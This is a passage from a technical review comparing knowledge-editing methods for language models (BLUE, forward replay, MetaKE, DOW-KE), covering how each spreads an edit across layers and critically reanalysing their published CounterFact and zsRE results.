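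Li and colleagues chose the first critical layer because, according to their theorem, the even split affects it most. They kept the last one because existing editors select the block on the assumption that the target is at its last layer, and BLUE should stay compatible with them. The theorem's bound might be a reason to give the first layer its own target if an editor changes that layer, but it isn't a reason to change that layer in the first place.

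BLUE edits only the first and last layers of the block, and at each one it requests all of the edit that is still missing. If each layer delivers a fraction c of what is requested, and the first layer's change reaches the last layer unaltered, the first layer supplies c of the edit and the last supplies c(1 − c), leaving (1 − c)² missing.

| | 80% delivery | 50% delivery |
|---|---|---|
| BLUE, supplied by the first layer | 80.0 | 50.0 |
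| BLUE, supplied by the last layer | 16.0 | 25.0 |
| BLUE, still missing | 4.0 | 25.0 |
| Even split over five layers, still missing | 5.9 | 24.6 |

The total is almost the same as with the even split, so BLUE should not produce much stronger edits from this arithmetic alone. Any large difference probably comes from the separate targets or the choice of layers. When delivery is good, BLUE essentially edits one early layer and adds a small correction at the end of the block. The natural control would be to edit only the first layer, with its own target, over the same long sequence of batches, but the main experiments don't include it.

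BLUE needs two searches per fact, but it updates two layers instead of five or six. In a test of 300 consecutive single edits, it reduced the average time per edit for every combination of editor and model except PRUNE on Llama 3. It saved little memory. For MEMIT, peak use fell by about 2% on Llama 3 and 3% on GPT-J.

### Results for 2,000 edits in sequence

The main experiment edits 2,000 facts in batches of 100. The table shows CounterFact scores for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, each with and without BLUE.

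| Model and editor | Efficacy, without | Efficacy, with | Generalisation, without | Generalisation, with | Specificity, without | Specificity, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 65.7 | 99.6 | 64.7 | 94.1 | 51.6 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 99.9 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 67.9 | 75.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 99.7 | 95.5 | 96.9 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 |
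| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 94.7 | 98.3 | 85.8 | 88.7 | 60.5 | 67.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 66.4 | 76.6 |

Across four editors, three models and eight scores (five on CounterFact and three on zsRE), BLUE improved 86 of 96 results. Li and colleagues summarise this as an average improvement of 35.59%. The figure is the mean of twelve percentages, one for each pair of editor and model:

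| Editor | Llama 3 | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 129.61 | 6.73 | 17.02 |
| PRUNE | 144.52 | 44.36 | 41.24 |
| RECT | 27.05 | 0.58 | 9.47 |
| AlphaEdit | 2.50 | 0.03 | 4.00 |

Two of the Llama 3 entries account for almost two thirds of the total. The median is about 13%, and AlphaEdit, the strongest of the four editors without BLUE, gains between 0.03% and 4%. MEMIT's entry for Llama 3 is itself a mean of eight relative changes, the largest of which is 391%, because consistency rose from 6.6 to 32.3. Averaging percentages this way gives most weight to cases where the original editor had broken the model.

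Li and colleagues also tested general abilities during 3,000 edits to Llama 3. Every 500 edits, they ran six tasks covering sentiment, paraphrase, grammatical acceptability, two kinds of inference, and the broad knowledge test MMLU. By the end, the models edited with MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT had lost almost all of these abilities. Adding BLUE to these editors preserved the abilities well, while AlphaEdit preserved them with or without BLUE.

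BLUE was tested on different pairs of layers in Llama 3, with 30 batches of 100 edits. Layers 4 and 8, the ends of the block, gave the best results with all four editors, which supports choosing them in this model. But every version edited two layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether two layers are better than one, or whether separate targets are better than shares.

The evidence from a larger model is weak. In Llama 2 13B, Li and colleagues edited layers 30 to 34 of 40, and late blocks like this did badly in MEMIT's own experiments. BLUE changed MEMIT's efficacy, generalisation and specificity on CounterFact by less than half a percentage point each. It raised AlphaEdit's efficacy from 52.3% to 78.8% but lowered its specificity from 50.5% to 44.3%, so neither version of AlphaEdit left the model working well.

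The results were better on UnKEBench, where each new answer is a whole paragraph. On Llama 3, BLUE raised MEMIT's BLEU score (a measure of overlap with the intended text) from 77.7 to 82.3 on the original questions and from 66.2 to 74.8 on paraphrased ones. AlphaEdit improved by similar amounts.

### The copied baselines and the missing keys

For their main comparison, Li and colleagues copied the original editors' scores from the AlphaEdit paper instead of rerunning the editors, "to avoid the energy consumption caused by redundant computation". This is reasonable if BLUE is the only difference between the two sets of runs, but the runs may also differ in whether the editor stored and protected the keys of earlier batches.

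Li and colleagues present the formula with stored keys as the general solution for sequential batches. They do not specify whether they used stored keys when combining MEMIT with BLUE, or whether the copied MEMIT runs used them. If only the BLUE runs used stored keys, the comparison does not separate the effect of BLUE from that of the stored keys.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Labyrinth and the Thread*, tested how much the stored keys matter. They edited the same three models with MEMIT over its usual block of layers, again with 2,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100. On Llama 3, efficacy was 57.4%, generalisation 54.8% and specificity 47.9% when each update ignored the earlier keys. With stored keys, the scores were 99.9%, 95.3% and 80.0%. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 9.3 before editing, 9.7 after editing with stored keys and 54 million after editing without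 them.

The copied scores for MEMIT on Llama 3 (65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6%) are much closer to the results without stored keys. The next table shows Wang and colleagues' results for MEMIT with stored keys beside the results for MEMIT plus BLUE.

| Model and method | Efficacy, CounterFact | Generalisation, CounterFact | Specificity, CounterFact | Efficacy, zsRE | Generalisation, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
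| Llama 3, whole block with stored keys | 99.9 | 95.3 | 80.0 | 95.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3, BLUE | 99.6 | 94.1 | 83.8 | 95.9 | 91.0 |
| GPT-J, whole block with stored keys | 99.8 | 96.5 | 74.9 | 99.7 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J, BLUE | 99.7 | 96.9 | 74.6 | 99.6 | 94.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, whole block with stored keys | 99.1 | 93.5 | 64.5 | 95.3 | 88.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, BLUE | 98.3 | 88.7 | 67.1 | 93.6 | 85.3 |

Storing the keys alone produces almost all of the improvement that Li and colleagues attribute to BLUE. BLUE has better specificity on Llama 3 and GPT-2 XL but generalises less well on GPT-2 XL. The figures come from different experiments, and Wang and colleagues set λ to 3,000, so differences of a few points may not be due to the choice of layers.

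The results for general abilities probably have the same explanation. Llama 3's scores on the same six tasks stayed largely stable over 2,000 edits when MEMIT used stored keys, and collapsed when it didn't. Even with stored keys, the average over the six tasks had fallen from 0.63 to 0.56 after 10,000 edits, mainly because MMLU fell from 0.56 to 0.36.

Wang and colleagues explain the effect of stored keys by comparing a sequence of updates with a single update for all the facts. Consider one layer with fixed keys and targets. Let Dₜ be the best single update for the first t batches, and let Aₜ = C + K₁K₁ᵀ + … + KₜKₜᵀ. By the normal equation, DₜAₜ is the sum of (V − W₀K)Kᵀ over these batches, where W₀ is the original matrix and V contains the required outputs. Subtracting Dₜ₋₁Aₜ from both sides leaves

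(Dₜ − Dₜ₋₁)Aₜ = (Vₜ − Wₜ₋₁Kₜ)Kₜᵀ

where Wₜ₋₁ = W₀ + Dₜ₋₁ is the matrix after the previous batch. This is exactly the equation for the next sequential update with stored keys. The sequence therefore ends with the same weights as one large batch, and in this simplified setting the number of updates causes no extra error. Without stored keys, each update fits only its own batch, and the updates no longer add up to a solution for all the facts.

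Editing in a sequence of batches and editing in a single batch are only approximately equivalent in a real model, because edits to earlier layers shift the keys of later ones and the editor finds new targets after each batch. Wang and colleagues describe the results as nearly identical. On Llama 3, efficacy was nearly the same, but generalisation was 95.3% for the sequence and 88.3% for the single batch, and specificity was 80.0% for the sequence and 87.5% for the single batch.

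Li and colleagues' own experiments provide further evidence that division doesn't cause the collapse. They ran ordinary PMET, which spreads its residual over the whole block with a square-root split, through the same sequence of 2,000 edits. On Llama 3, it reached 99.5% efficacy, 90.8% generalisation and 76.1% specificity, far above the copied scores for MEMIT. Their code probably stored earlier keys for PMET, which may explain the difference.

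AlphaEdit provides a cleaner comparison because stored keys are part of the method. When Wang and colleagues removed them, AlphaEdit's efficacy on Llama 3 fell to 56.4%, despite the null-space projection. Its normal scores on that model are reliable. The copied specificity of 67.9% is close to the 69.0% that Suresh and Hariharan obtained with the released code and the 68.6% that Wang and colleagues obtained. BLUE's specificity of 75.2% is clearly higher, and BLUE also raised generalisation by three points.

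BLUE's gain in specificity with AlphaEdit is even larger on GPT-2 XL (ten points), but Li and colleagues also changed a parameter, α, to keep the matrices invertible. They set it to 1 for Llama 3, 95 for GPT-J and 80 for GPT-2 XL. If α multiplies the identity matrix in AlphaEdit's formula, as its purpose suggests, the two higher values penalise large weight changes much more strongly and could improve specificity without BLUE. The Llama 3 result is therefore the best evidence for BLUE in sequential editing, because a value of 1 leaves the published formula unchanged.

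Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce AlphaEdit's fluency and consistency scores for generated text. Even the unedited Llama 3 had a consistency of only 3.6 in their runs, compared with 24.1 in the copied results. But Li and colleagues measured 24.2 for the unedited model in another experiment, so their evaluation appears to match the one used for the copied scores.

### One batch of 10,000 facts

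Li and colleagues also compared the editors when writing 10,000 facts in a single batch. This avoids the main problem with the sequential comparison, because single-batch editing doesn't use stored keys.

| Model and editor | Efficacy, without | Efficacy, with | Generalisation, without | Generalisation, with | Specificity, without | Specificity, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 93.5 | 99.3 | 74.1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 79.3 |
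| Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 88.9 | 98.6 | 69.9 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 79.6 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.7 | 99.6 | 87.1 | 97.4 | 74.1 | 64.9 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 99.4 | 86.7 | 95.5 | 69.7 | 69.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 79.6 | 87.5 | 65.9 | 78.1 | 70.0 | 65.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 94.1 | 76.3 | 81.2 | 64.5 | 64.5 |

With MEMIT, BLUE raised generalisation by 10 to 20 points on all three models and lowered specificity by 5 to 9 points. The harmonic mean of the three scores rose from 83.2 to 90.0 on Llama 3 and from 71.4 to 75.9 on GPT-2 XL, but fell from 85.4 to 84.0 on GPT-J. Across all editors and scores, BLUE improved 68 of 96 results. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it affects unrelated knowledge more in this setting.

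Lowering λ also raises edit success and reduces specificity. On Llama 3, efficacy and generalisation had plenty of room to rise, so a lower λ might have produced the same gains with the even split. BLUE kept each editor's original settings, so the experiment can't show whether the gains came from a better choice of layers or from a stronger edit. Separating the two would require varying λ for both methods and comparing their generalisation at the same specificity.

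AlphaEdit seems to have gained generalisation on the two GPT models without losing much specificity. On GPT-J, generalisation rose by almost nine points while specificity barely changed, and fluency rose from 588 to 620. On GPT-2 XL, generalisation rose by five points with no loss of specificity. If the higher values of α also applied here, they may account for part of this improvement.

### BLUE combined with PMET

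Li and colleagues designed BLUE for editors with an even split, but they also tried it with PMET. The next table gives the CounterFact results for 2,000 edits in sequence and for a single large batch.

| Test and model | Generalisation, PMET | Generalisation, with BLUE | Specificity, PMET | Specificity, with BLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence, Llama 3 | 90.8 | 94.1 | 76.1 | 83.8 |
| Sequence, GPT-J | 93.9 | 92.8 | 72.3 | 77.6 |
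| Sequence, GPT-2 XL | 87.3 | 85.6 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| Batch, Llama 3 | 86.2 | 81.5 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| Batch, GPT-J | 92.5 | 87.2 | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| Batch, GPT-2 XL | 70.5 | 54.5 | 66.4 | 73.5 |

BLUE lowered PMET's generalisation and raised its specificity, except with sequential edits on Llama 3. With MEMIT in a single batch, it had instead raised generalisation and lowered specificity. PMET's losses in generalisation were also large on zsRE, where its score after sequential edits fell from 96.1% to 87.4% on GPT-J and from 87.1% to 80.5% on GPT-2 XL.

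Li and colleagues suggest two reasons for the limited benefit. First, the square-root split may already preserve more of the edit than the even split, leaving BLUE less to improve. Second, PMET leaves the attention part of its edit out of the weights, and two layers may be too few to compensate. If BLUE's edits were stronger than MEMIT's and weaker than PMET's, that would explain its opposite effects on the two methods.

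The exception, Llama 3 under sequential editing, is doubtful. All five CounterFact scores for PMET with BLUE (99.57, 94.13, 83.77, 626.26 and 32.29) are identical to those for MEMIT with BLUE. Their zsRE scores differ, as expected for methods that compute their targets differently, so one set of CounterFact scores is probably a copying error. If the scores belong to PMET, the main comparison is missing the CounterFact results for MEMIT with BLUE on Llama 3, including the rise in consistency that contributes most to its gain of 129.61%.

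## Setting each layer's target by forward replay or learned feedback

BLUE needs a second gradient search to find its second target, and it leaves the middle layers of the block unused. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (Wei Liu, Hongkai Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives every layer its own target with a single search. MetaKE keeps the even split but takes the expected weight update into account when choosing the target vector.

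An edit can fall short because the target is wrong for its layer, the weight update writes only part of the requested change, or later modules weaken the written change or alter its direction. Forward replay addresses the wrong target and the effect of later modules, while MetaKE addresses the incomplete update.

### One search and one forward pass

MEMIT searches for a target at the last critical layer, and forward replay searches at the first. In Llama 3 8B, the critical layers are 4 to 8, so MEMIT searches at layer 8 and forward replay at layer 4.

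1. Search for a target vector at layer 4, at the last token of the subject.
2. Insert this vector into the unedited model and run it forward to layer 8. The states that appear at the same token after layers 5, 6, 7 and 8 are the targets for those layers.
3. Edit the layers from shallow to deep with the usual batch formula, asking each one for the whole difference between its target and its present state.

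The five targets are compatible because they all occurred in one run of the model, and that run ended in the new answer. The states at layer 5 in that run must also lead to the new answer, since the layers after it always give the same output for the same input. This holds only for the states at all token positions together. Attention carries the subject's state to later tokens, so their states change in the replay too, but the editor sets targets only at the subject's last token.

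The targets for layers 5 to 8 matter because layer 4 falls short of its own. If layer 4 reached its target exactly, the rest of the forward pass would follow and layers 5 to 8 would need no editing.

Starting at layer 4 also accounts for an effect that MEMIT's search leaves out. When MEMIT tries out a vector at layer 8, the attention modules up to that layer have already carried the subject's old state to the words after it. After the edit, those modules carry a changed state. A search at layer 4 takes this into account because its gradients pass through those modules. BLUE's first search does the same, but its two searches may find states that each produce the answer but wouldn't occur together in one forward pass.

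The replay passes through only four layers, so Wei Liu and colleagues say the method needs almost the same amount of computation as MEMIT. They give no timings, and each step of the search must also send gradients through four more layers, a modest addition in a model with 32. The released code, *FE*, by the GitHub user jugechengzi, includes an option that needs more computation because it runs a gradient search at every layer. The paper doesn't report results for that option, which would show whether compatibility matters or whether any accurate target would do.

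### Why a share sent back from the last layer may not fit

Under the even split, layer 4 should add a vector in the direction of the edit residual, which points from the current state at layer 8 towards the target there. If layer 4 adds a small change d, the change at layer 8 is Jd, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes pass through the modules in between. The change keeps its direction only if d is an eigenvector of J. Wei Liu and colleagues see no reason to expect this, because J depends only on the modules between the two layers, while the direction of the edit residual also depends on the modules before and after them.

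The even split still works because a weaker condition is enough. A sufficiently small change brings the state closer to the target if the change arrives at an angle of less than 90 degrees to the edit residual. This holds for every direction if the symmetric part of J, (J + Jᵀ)/2, is positive definite.

To measure how far a change turns on its way to layer 8, they wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 with MEMIT. The cosine similarity between the change a layer wrote and the change that arrived at layer 8 was 0.34 for layer 4, 0.41 for layer 5, 0.54 for layer 6 and 0.72 for layer 7. A cosine of 0.34 is an angle of 70 degrees, so for each unit that arrives in the intended direction, 2.8 units arrive at right angles to it.

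An invented two-layer example shows how this affects an edit. The edit needs a change of (10, 0) at the last layer, the modules between the two layers turn a change (a, b) into (a − b, a + b), and each layer writes half of what the editor requests. The cosine here is 0.71, about the same as for layer 7.

| Rule | Request to the first layer | What arrives | Gap for the last layer | Length still missing at the end |
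|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | (5, 0) | (2.5, 2.5) | (7.5, −2.5) | 4.0 |
| Whole residual, sent back | (10, 0) | (5, 5) | (5, −5) | 3.5 |
| Forward replay | (5, −5) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 2.5 |

With either backward rule, the first layer introduces an error perpendicular to the intended direction, and the last layer has to remove it. Forward replay instead sets the first layer's target to a vector that will point in the intended direction by the time it reaches the last layer.

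Wei Liu and colleagues tested the same three rules in Llama 3. The next table gives the length of the gap at layer 8 after each update, as a percentage of its original length. Editing layer 8 alone left 55%.

| Rule | After layer 4 | After layer 5 | After layer 6 | After layer 7 | After layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 96 | 91 | 83 | 69 | 36 |
| Whole residual, sent back | 119 | 90 | 74 | 56 | 23 |
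| Forward replay | 37 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

In practice, the even split is very uneven, with layer 4 closing 4 points of the gap and layer 8 closing 33. Incomplete writing alone can't explain this, because if each of the five layers delivered half of its assigned change with no loss in transit, the first would close 10 points and the last 25.

Sending back the whole residual at layer 4 widens the gap to 119% of its original length. If the gap has length 1 and a change of length s has cosine c with the gap, the new gap has squared length 1 − 2cs + s². The gap therefore shrinks only if s is less than 2c, which is 0.68 for layer 4. The measured 119% corresponds to s = 1.07, and a step one fifth as long should leave 95%, close to the 96% measured for the even split. Even the best possible length would leave 94%, so a different divisor could hardly improve layer 4's contribution, because the change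 is poorly aligned with the gap.

Forward replay and the undivided backward rule both ask every layer for everything still missing, yet one leaves 3% and the other 23%. The direction of the targets is the likeliest reason. The comparison isn't exact, since the two rules aim at different states at layer 8, and a state that the model reaches by itself from layer 4 may be easier to approach. (The paper puts forward replay's final gap at less than a tenth of both others, which is true only of the even split.)

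Forward replay uses the same weight formula, so it doesn't fix the incomplete write. Chen and colleagues later found that each layer still produces only about half of its intended change. If five such layers in a row were each set to make the whole remaining change, 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the total change would still be missing.

### Results for 2,000 facts in one batch

Wei Liu and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts in a single batch, using zsRE and a version of CounterFact for mass editing. They took all settings, including the choice of layers, from EasyEdit, a public collection of editing code. Besides the usual success scores, they counted exact matches, which require the model to produce the new answer in freely generated text.

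Their measures of side effects come from *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same authors. The measures compare the model's behaviour before and after editing instead of checking for right answers. One is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, and another is the overlap between the most probable next tokens. These avoid the weakness of zsRE's specificity score, but the results are not directly comparable with the specificity figures in other papers.

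| Test and method on Llama 3 | Efficacy | Efficacy, exact | Generalisation | Generalisation, exact | KL divergence | Top-token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, layer 8 only | 76.2 | 59.7 | 48.3 | 21.0 | 0.28 | 80.5 |
| CounterFact, MEMIT | 97.4 | 94.3 | 78.7 | 48.0 | 0.41 | 77.5 |
| CounterFact, BLUE | 98.4 | 96.9 | 90.0 | 60.1 | 0.35 | 81.0 |
| CounterFact, forward replay | 99.9 | 99.8 | 93.0 | 61.0 | 0.34 | 82.7 |
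| zsRE, layer 8 only | 83.9 | 67.2 | 79.2 | 59.0 | 0.71 | 43.3 |
| zsRE, MEMIT | 92.6 | 82.0 | 87.6 | 72.6 | 0.60 | 45.3 |
| zsRE, BLUE | 94.6 | 85.6 | 90.9 | 78.2 | 0.18 | 66.7 |
| zsRE, forward replay | 97.6 | 93.0 | 93.6 | 84.3 | 0.09 | 75.6 |

Forward replay beats MEMIT on every score. Its edits are both stronger and less disruptive, a combination that lowering λ could not have produced.

On CounterFact, however, BLUE already achieves most of the improvement in generalisation. Unlike MEMIT, both BLUE and forward replay are set up to make the whole edit at layer 4, using a target found at that layer. In the gap measurements, layer 4 accounted for about two thirds of what forward replay achieved. The gain in specificity may therefore come from moving the edit to an early layer, as Wei Liu and colleagues suggest. Editing layer 4 alone with its own target would test this, but their single-layer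 baseline edits layer 8, at the other end of the block.

Forward replay has a large lead over BLUE on GPT-2 XL, where its generalisation on CounterFact is 93.6%, compared with 82.7% for BLUE and 82.1% for MEMIT. On GPT-J, forward replay and BLUE are close, and BLUE has more exact matches on CounterFact paraphrases (69.2% against 65.7%).

Forward replay also improved three other editors on Llama 3. With AlphaEdit, generalisation on CounterFact rose from 76.3% to 92.2% and the overlap from 71.2% to 77.1%. The similar gains for PRUNE and RECT add little evidence, because both editors score almost the same as MEMIT in a single batch.

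All these results come from one large update. When Chen and colleagues instead applied 2,000 edits in 20 successive batches, they found forward replay relatively weak. Wei Liu and colleagues identify another limitation, that most of the editing falls on the early layers. Forward replay gives each layer a better target, but it doesn't determine how much each layer should contribute.

### MetaKE: choosing the target with the weight update in view

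The usual search for a target vector does not account for the realisation ratio, which differs from fact to fact. In MetaKE, Shuxin Liu and colleagues learn the target from the outcome of the edit, using two nested optimisation problems.

The lower problem is the ordinary weight update for a given target v. The upper problem chooses v to minimise a loss on the model with this update applied. The loss includes the two terms used in the usual search, which are the negative log probability of the new answer and the KL term. It also adds the squared distance between v and the target that the usual search found.

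An exact gradient for the upper problem would have to pass through the updates of all the layers, each of which changes the input to the next. MetaKE replaces them with an update to the last layer alone:

Δ = (v − Wk)M, where M = kᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + kkᵀP + I)⁻¹

This is AlphaEdit's formula for one fact, with k the key at the last layer, P the projection that protects general knowledge, and Kₚ the keys of earlier edits. MetaKE computes M once and holds it fixed. In each of 15 rounds, it adds Δ to the weights temporarily, runs the model, and sends the gradient of the loss back through M to adjust v. It then discards the temporary weights and passes the final v to AlphaEdit, which edits the whole block.

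At that stage MetaKE keeps the even split. It divides by the number of edited layers remaining, so the shares stay equal even when the edited layers are not consecutive.

### What the feedback can change

For a single fact, the realisation ratio doesn't depend on the target, so feedback can't raise it. Feedback can make the request larger, and a fact with a ratio of 0.5 needs a request twice as large as the intended change.

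Shuxin Liu and colleagues derive this lower limit on the request and add an upper limit by requiring the undelivered part to stay below a tolerance. The upper limit is harder to justify, because the undelivered part never enters the model and so can't do harm there. Limiting the size of the weight change would make more sense, since a longer request produces a larger change.

They also report that MetaKE achieved a larger fraction of its planned residuals than AlphaEdit on 500 zsRE requests to GPT-2 XL. By their formula, this can't be a direct effect of better targets on single facts. It could come from facts in the same batch that now reinforce one another, or from shifts in the keys after earlier updates.

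The one-layer look-ahead may not match the final edit. If every layer delivers 50%, the look-ahead favours a request twice as long as needed. Five layers with an even split would then deliver 75% of that request, or one and a half times the intended change. The penalty on moving away from the original target should limit this overshoot, and losses in transit would offset some of it.

The approximation seems adequate for guiding the search. Shuxin Liu and colleagues compared its gradient with the exact gradient through all the layers on 100 zsRE requests to GPT-2 XL. After 5,000 earlier edits, the median cosine between the two was 0.64, and they agreed in general direction for 94% of requests. One step along the approximate gradient lowered the loss 84% as much as a step along the exact one.

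### Results and the sources of MetaKE's gain

The main experiment writes 2,000 facts in batches of 100 and averages three runs. These are the CounterFact scores:

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 86.2 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3, AlphaEdit with BLUE | 99.9 | 97.6 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3, MetaKE | 100.0 | 98.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.5 | 76.1 |
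| GPT-J, AlphaEdit with BLUE | 99.7 | 97.8 | 76.1 |
| GPT-J, MetaKE | 99.9 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 99.4 | 94.4 | 66.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit with BLUE | 99.1 | 92.0 | 69.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, MetaKE | 99.7 | 94.9 | 72.6 |

MetaKE leads throughout, but only narrowly over BLUE on Llama 3 and GPT-J. Its gain of almost 12 points in generalisation over AlphaEdit on Llama 3 depends on an unusual baseline. AlphaEdit's own paper reports higher generalisation (94.2%) and lower specificity (67.9%) on Llama 3 than this baseline, so the balance between edit strength and preservation seems to differ between the two runs.

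In an ablation on Llama 3 with zsRE, generalisation was 88.4% without the feedback and 92.5% with it. A version that kept the 15 rounds but removed the protected knowledge from M reached 90.8%. More than half of the gain thus comes from refining the target against a simulated edit, and the rest from including the preservation constraint in the simulation.

Another experiment casts doubt on how much the incomplete write matters for edit success. From 2,000 zsRE requests to GPT-2 XL, Shuxin Liu and colleagues selected the 400 with the highest ρ and the 400 with the lowest, then varied the weight of the KL term in the original search. With AlphaEdit at the default weight, efficacy was 93.8% for the high group and 94.0% for the low one. If the incomplete write were the main cause of failure, the low group should have done clearly worse. The best KL weights did differ between the groups, as the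 theory predicts, but using separate weights would have raised AlphaEdit's efficacy by only about half a point in each. MetaKE scored 98.7% for the high group and 98.2% for the low one at the default weight, improving on AlphaEdit by about the same amount in both.

In single runs on GPT-J, the method also worked with other weight formulas. With MEMIT's formula, generalisation rose from 95.8% to 97.7% and specificity from 64.1% to 74.3%. This rise in specificity is surprisingly large for a change of targets, and it matches what Wang and colleagues obtained by storing the keys of earlier batches. On Llama 2 13B, MetaKE raised AlphaEdit's generalisation from 83.3% to 92.7% and its specificity from 65.5% to 67.0%.

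MetaKE took 1.35 to 1.66 times as long as AlphaEdit and used up to 21% more memory. Most of its protection of neighbouring facts seems to come from parts of the method other than the KL term in its upper loss. On GPT-J, removing that term lowered specificity by only 0.8 points and reduced the time taken by 11%. Replacing the term's prompt with five prompts about neighbouring facts raised specificity by less than half a point and took 49% longer.

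MetaKE does not address the weakening of a change as it passes through later edited layers. Its look-ahead writes only to the last edited layer, so the change has no other edited layers to cross. The final edit then distributes equal shares back to the earlier layers, as MEMIT does.

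## How much of the requested change arrives: DOW-KE

DOW-KE, which Chen and colleagues presented in August 2026, accounts for the losses between layers. It optimises the updates to all the edited layers together, without a target vector. Chen and colleagues also measured how much of a requested change an ordinary editor delivers, and use the losses to argue for their method.

### The two conditions for an exact split

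The even split is exact if each layer writes its full share at the edited key and each share reaches the last edited layer intact, without interference from other facts in the batch. Chen and colleagues tested both conditions with AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B and CounterFact.

To check how much each layer writes, they computed the realisation ratio

⟨Δk, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

where r is the layer's share and Δk is the change that the layer makes at the edited key. The ratio was near 0.5, so a typical layer wrote about half of its share. For a single fact this corresponds to ρ = 1. The ratio counts only the part of Δk that lies along r, so it misses any error at right angles to the share.

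They measured directional fidelity, the cosine between the direction inserted at a layer and the direction that arrives at layer 8, the last layer. It was multiplied by roughly 0.73 for each layer crossed, which gives 0.73 for layer 7 and about 0.28 for layer 4. These values are fairly close to the cosines that Wei Liu and colleagues measured for MEMIT in the same model.

Chen and colleagues attribute part of the transport loss to dilution, because later layers keep adding to the stream and the edit becomes a smaller part of it. Dilution may weaken the edit's influence on the answer, but it can't cause a gap between the requested and actual change at layer 8. The stream is a sum, so the edit's contribution stays the same unless later attention modules and MLPs respond to their altered input.

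After all five updates, the state at layer 8 was still about 0.33 of its original distance from the target. This remaining fraction shrank as Chen and colleagues widened the block from layer 8 alone to layers 7 and 8, then 6 to 8 and finally 4 to 8, but it never reached zero.

### A numerical illustration

To see how the two losses combine, suppose a layer delivers 0.5 × 0.73ᵈ of its share, where d is its distance from the last edited layer. If layers 7 and 8 are edited, layer 7's share is half of the edit residual. It delivers 36.5% of that share, which leaves 82% of the residual. Layer 8 then removes half of what remains, leaving 41%. The next table extends the calculation to other blocks and compares it with layers that write half of their shares but lose nothing in transit.

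| Block and rule | Unrealised fraction with transport loss | Unrealised fraction without transport loss |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two layers, even split | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Three layers, even split | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Five layers, even split | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Ten layers, even split | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Five layers, square-root split | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The calculation gives 0.34 for five layers, close to the measured 0.33. It also predicts that 97%, 92%, 84%, 69% and 34% of the gap remains after each of the five updates in turn. Each figure is within two percentage points of what Wei Liu and colleagues measured in their MEMIT experiment.

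Transport loss explains why adding layers soon stops helping. Without it, each extra layer would continue to reduce the gap. With it, the earliest layers contribute almost nothing, and even an unlimited number of them would leave a gap of about 0.33. But transport loss alone can't leave a gap at the end, because the last layer's change crosses no other edited layer.

The calculation simplifies by treating a cosine as a loss of size. A change that rotates on its way to layer 8 can keep its length or even grow, which adds an error at right angles to the gap. This error stays small under the even split because the early shares are small, but the calculation fails for larger shares. When Wei Liu and colleagues assigned the whole edit residual to layer 4, the gap widened, whereas the calculation predicts that 86% of it would remain. The square-root split assigns 45% of the residual to the first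 layer, so its figure of 0.27 is less reliable than the figures for the even split.

### Why scaling up the updates doesn't help

One way to make up for a missing third of the change is to enlarge every update, which Chen and colleagues tried by multiplying AlphaEdit's finished weight changes by a factor α. At any key k′, the layer's output then changes by αΔk′ instead of Δk′, so an update that is 50% larger writes 50% more at the edited key and also disturbs every unrelated key 50% more. As α changed, efficacy and generalisation moved in one direction and specificity moved in the other, and no value of α improved all three.

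The harmonic mean of the three scores peaked at 86.89 with α = 0.9, when the updates were 10% smaller than AlphaEdit's. By this measure the edits were already slightly too strong, although a third of the requested change was missing. This is probably because the target vector includes a safety margin. Chen and colleagues point out that existing methods push the target further than the new answer requires, so that the edit survives later losses. An unrealised fraction of 0.33 therefore doesn't mean that the edit is a third too weak, and closing the gap isn't a good aim in itself.

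### Why better targets leave the realisation ratio unchanged

Chen and colleagues also measured the realisation ratio with targets from forward replay, which takes every layer's target from a single forward run. The ratio stayed near 0.5, almost the same as with the even split.

The update equation explains this result. For a batch with keys K and requested changes R, the layer writes RS, where S = Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹K has one row and one column per fact. AlphaEdit's formula has the same structure with a different S. The realisation ratio of fact i is

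Sᵢᵢ + Σⱼ Sⱼᵢ ⟨rⱼ, rᵢ⟩ / ‖rᵢ‖²

with the sum running over the other facts in the batch. The first term depends only on the keys and the preservation constraint. For a single fact it is the fraction ρ / (1 + ρ), which Shuxin Liu and colleagues derived in the MetaKE paper. The targets affect only the sum, which is large only if facts with overlapping keys also request similar or opposite changes.

Chen and colleagues conclude that better targets can't remove the loss as long as a separate equation converts those targets into weights. This is true of each layer, but the losses don't have to add up to a large gap. In the MEMIT experiment, forward replay nearly closed the gap by setting each layer's target to the full change still missing.

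### How DOW-KE optimises all the layers together

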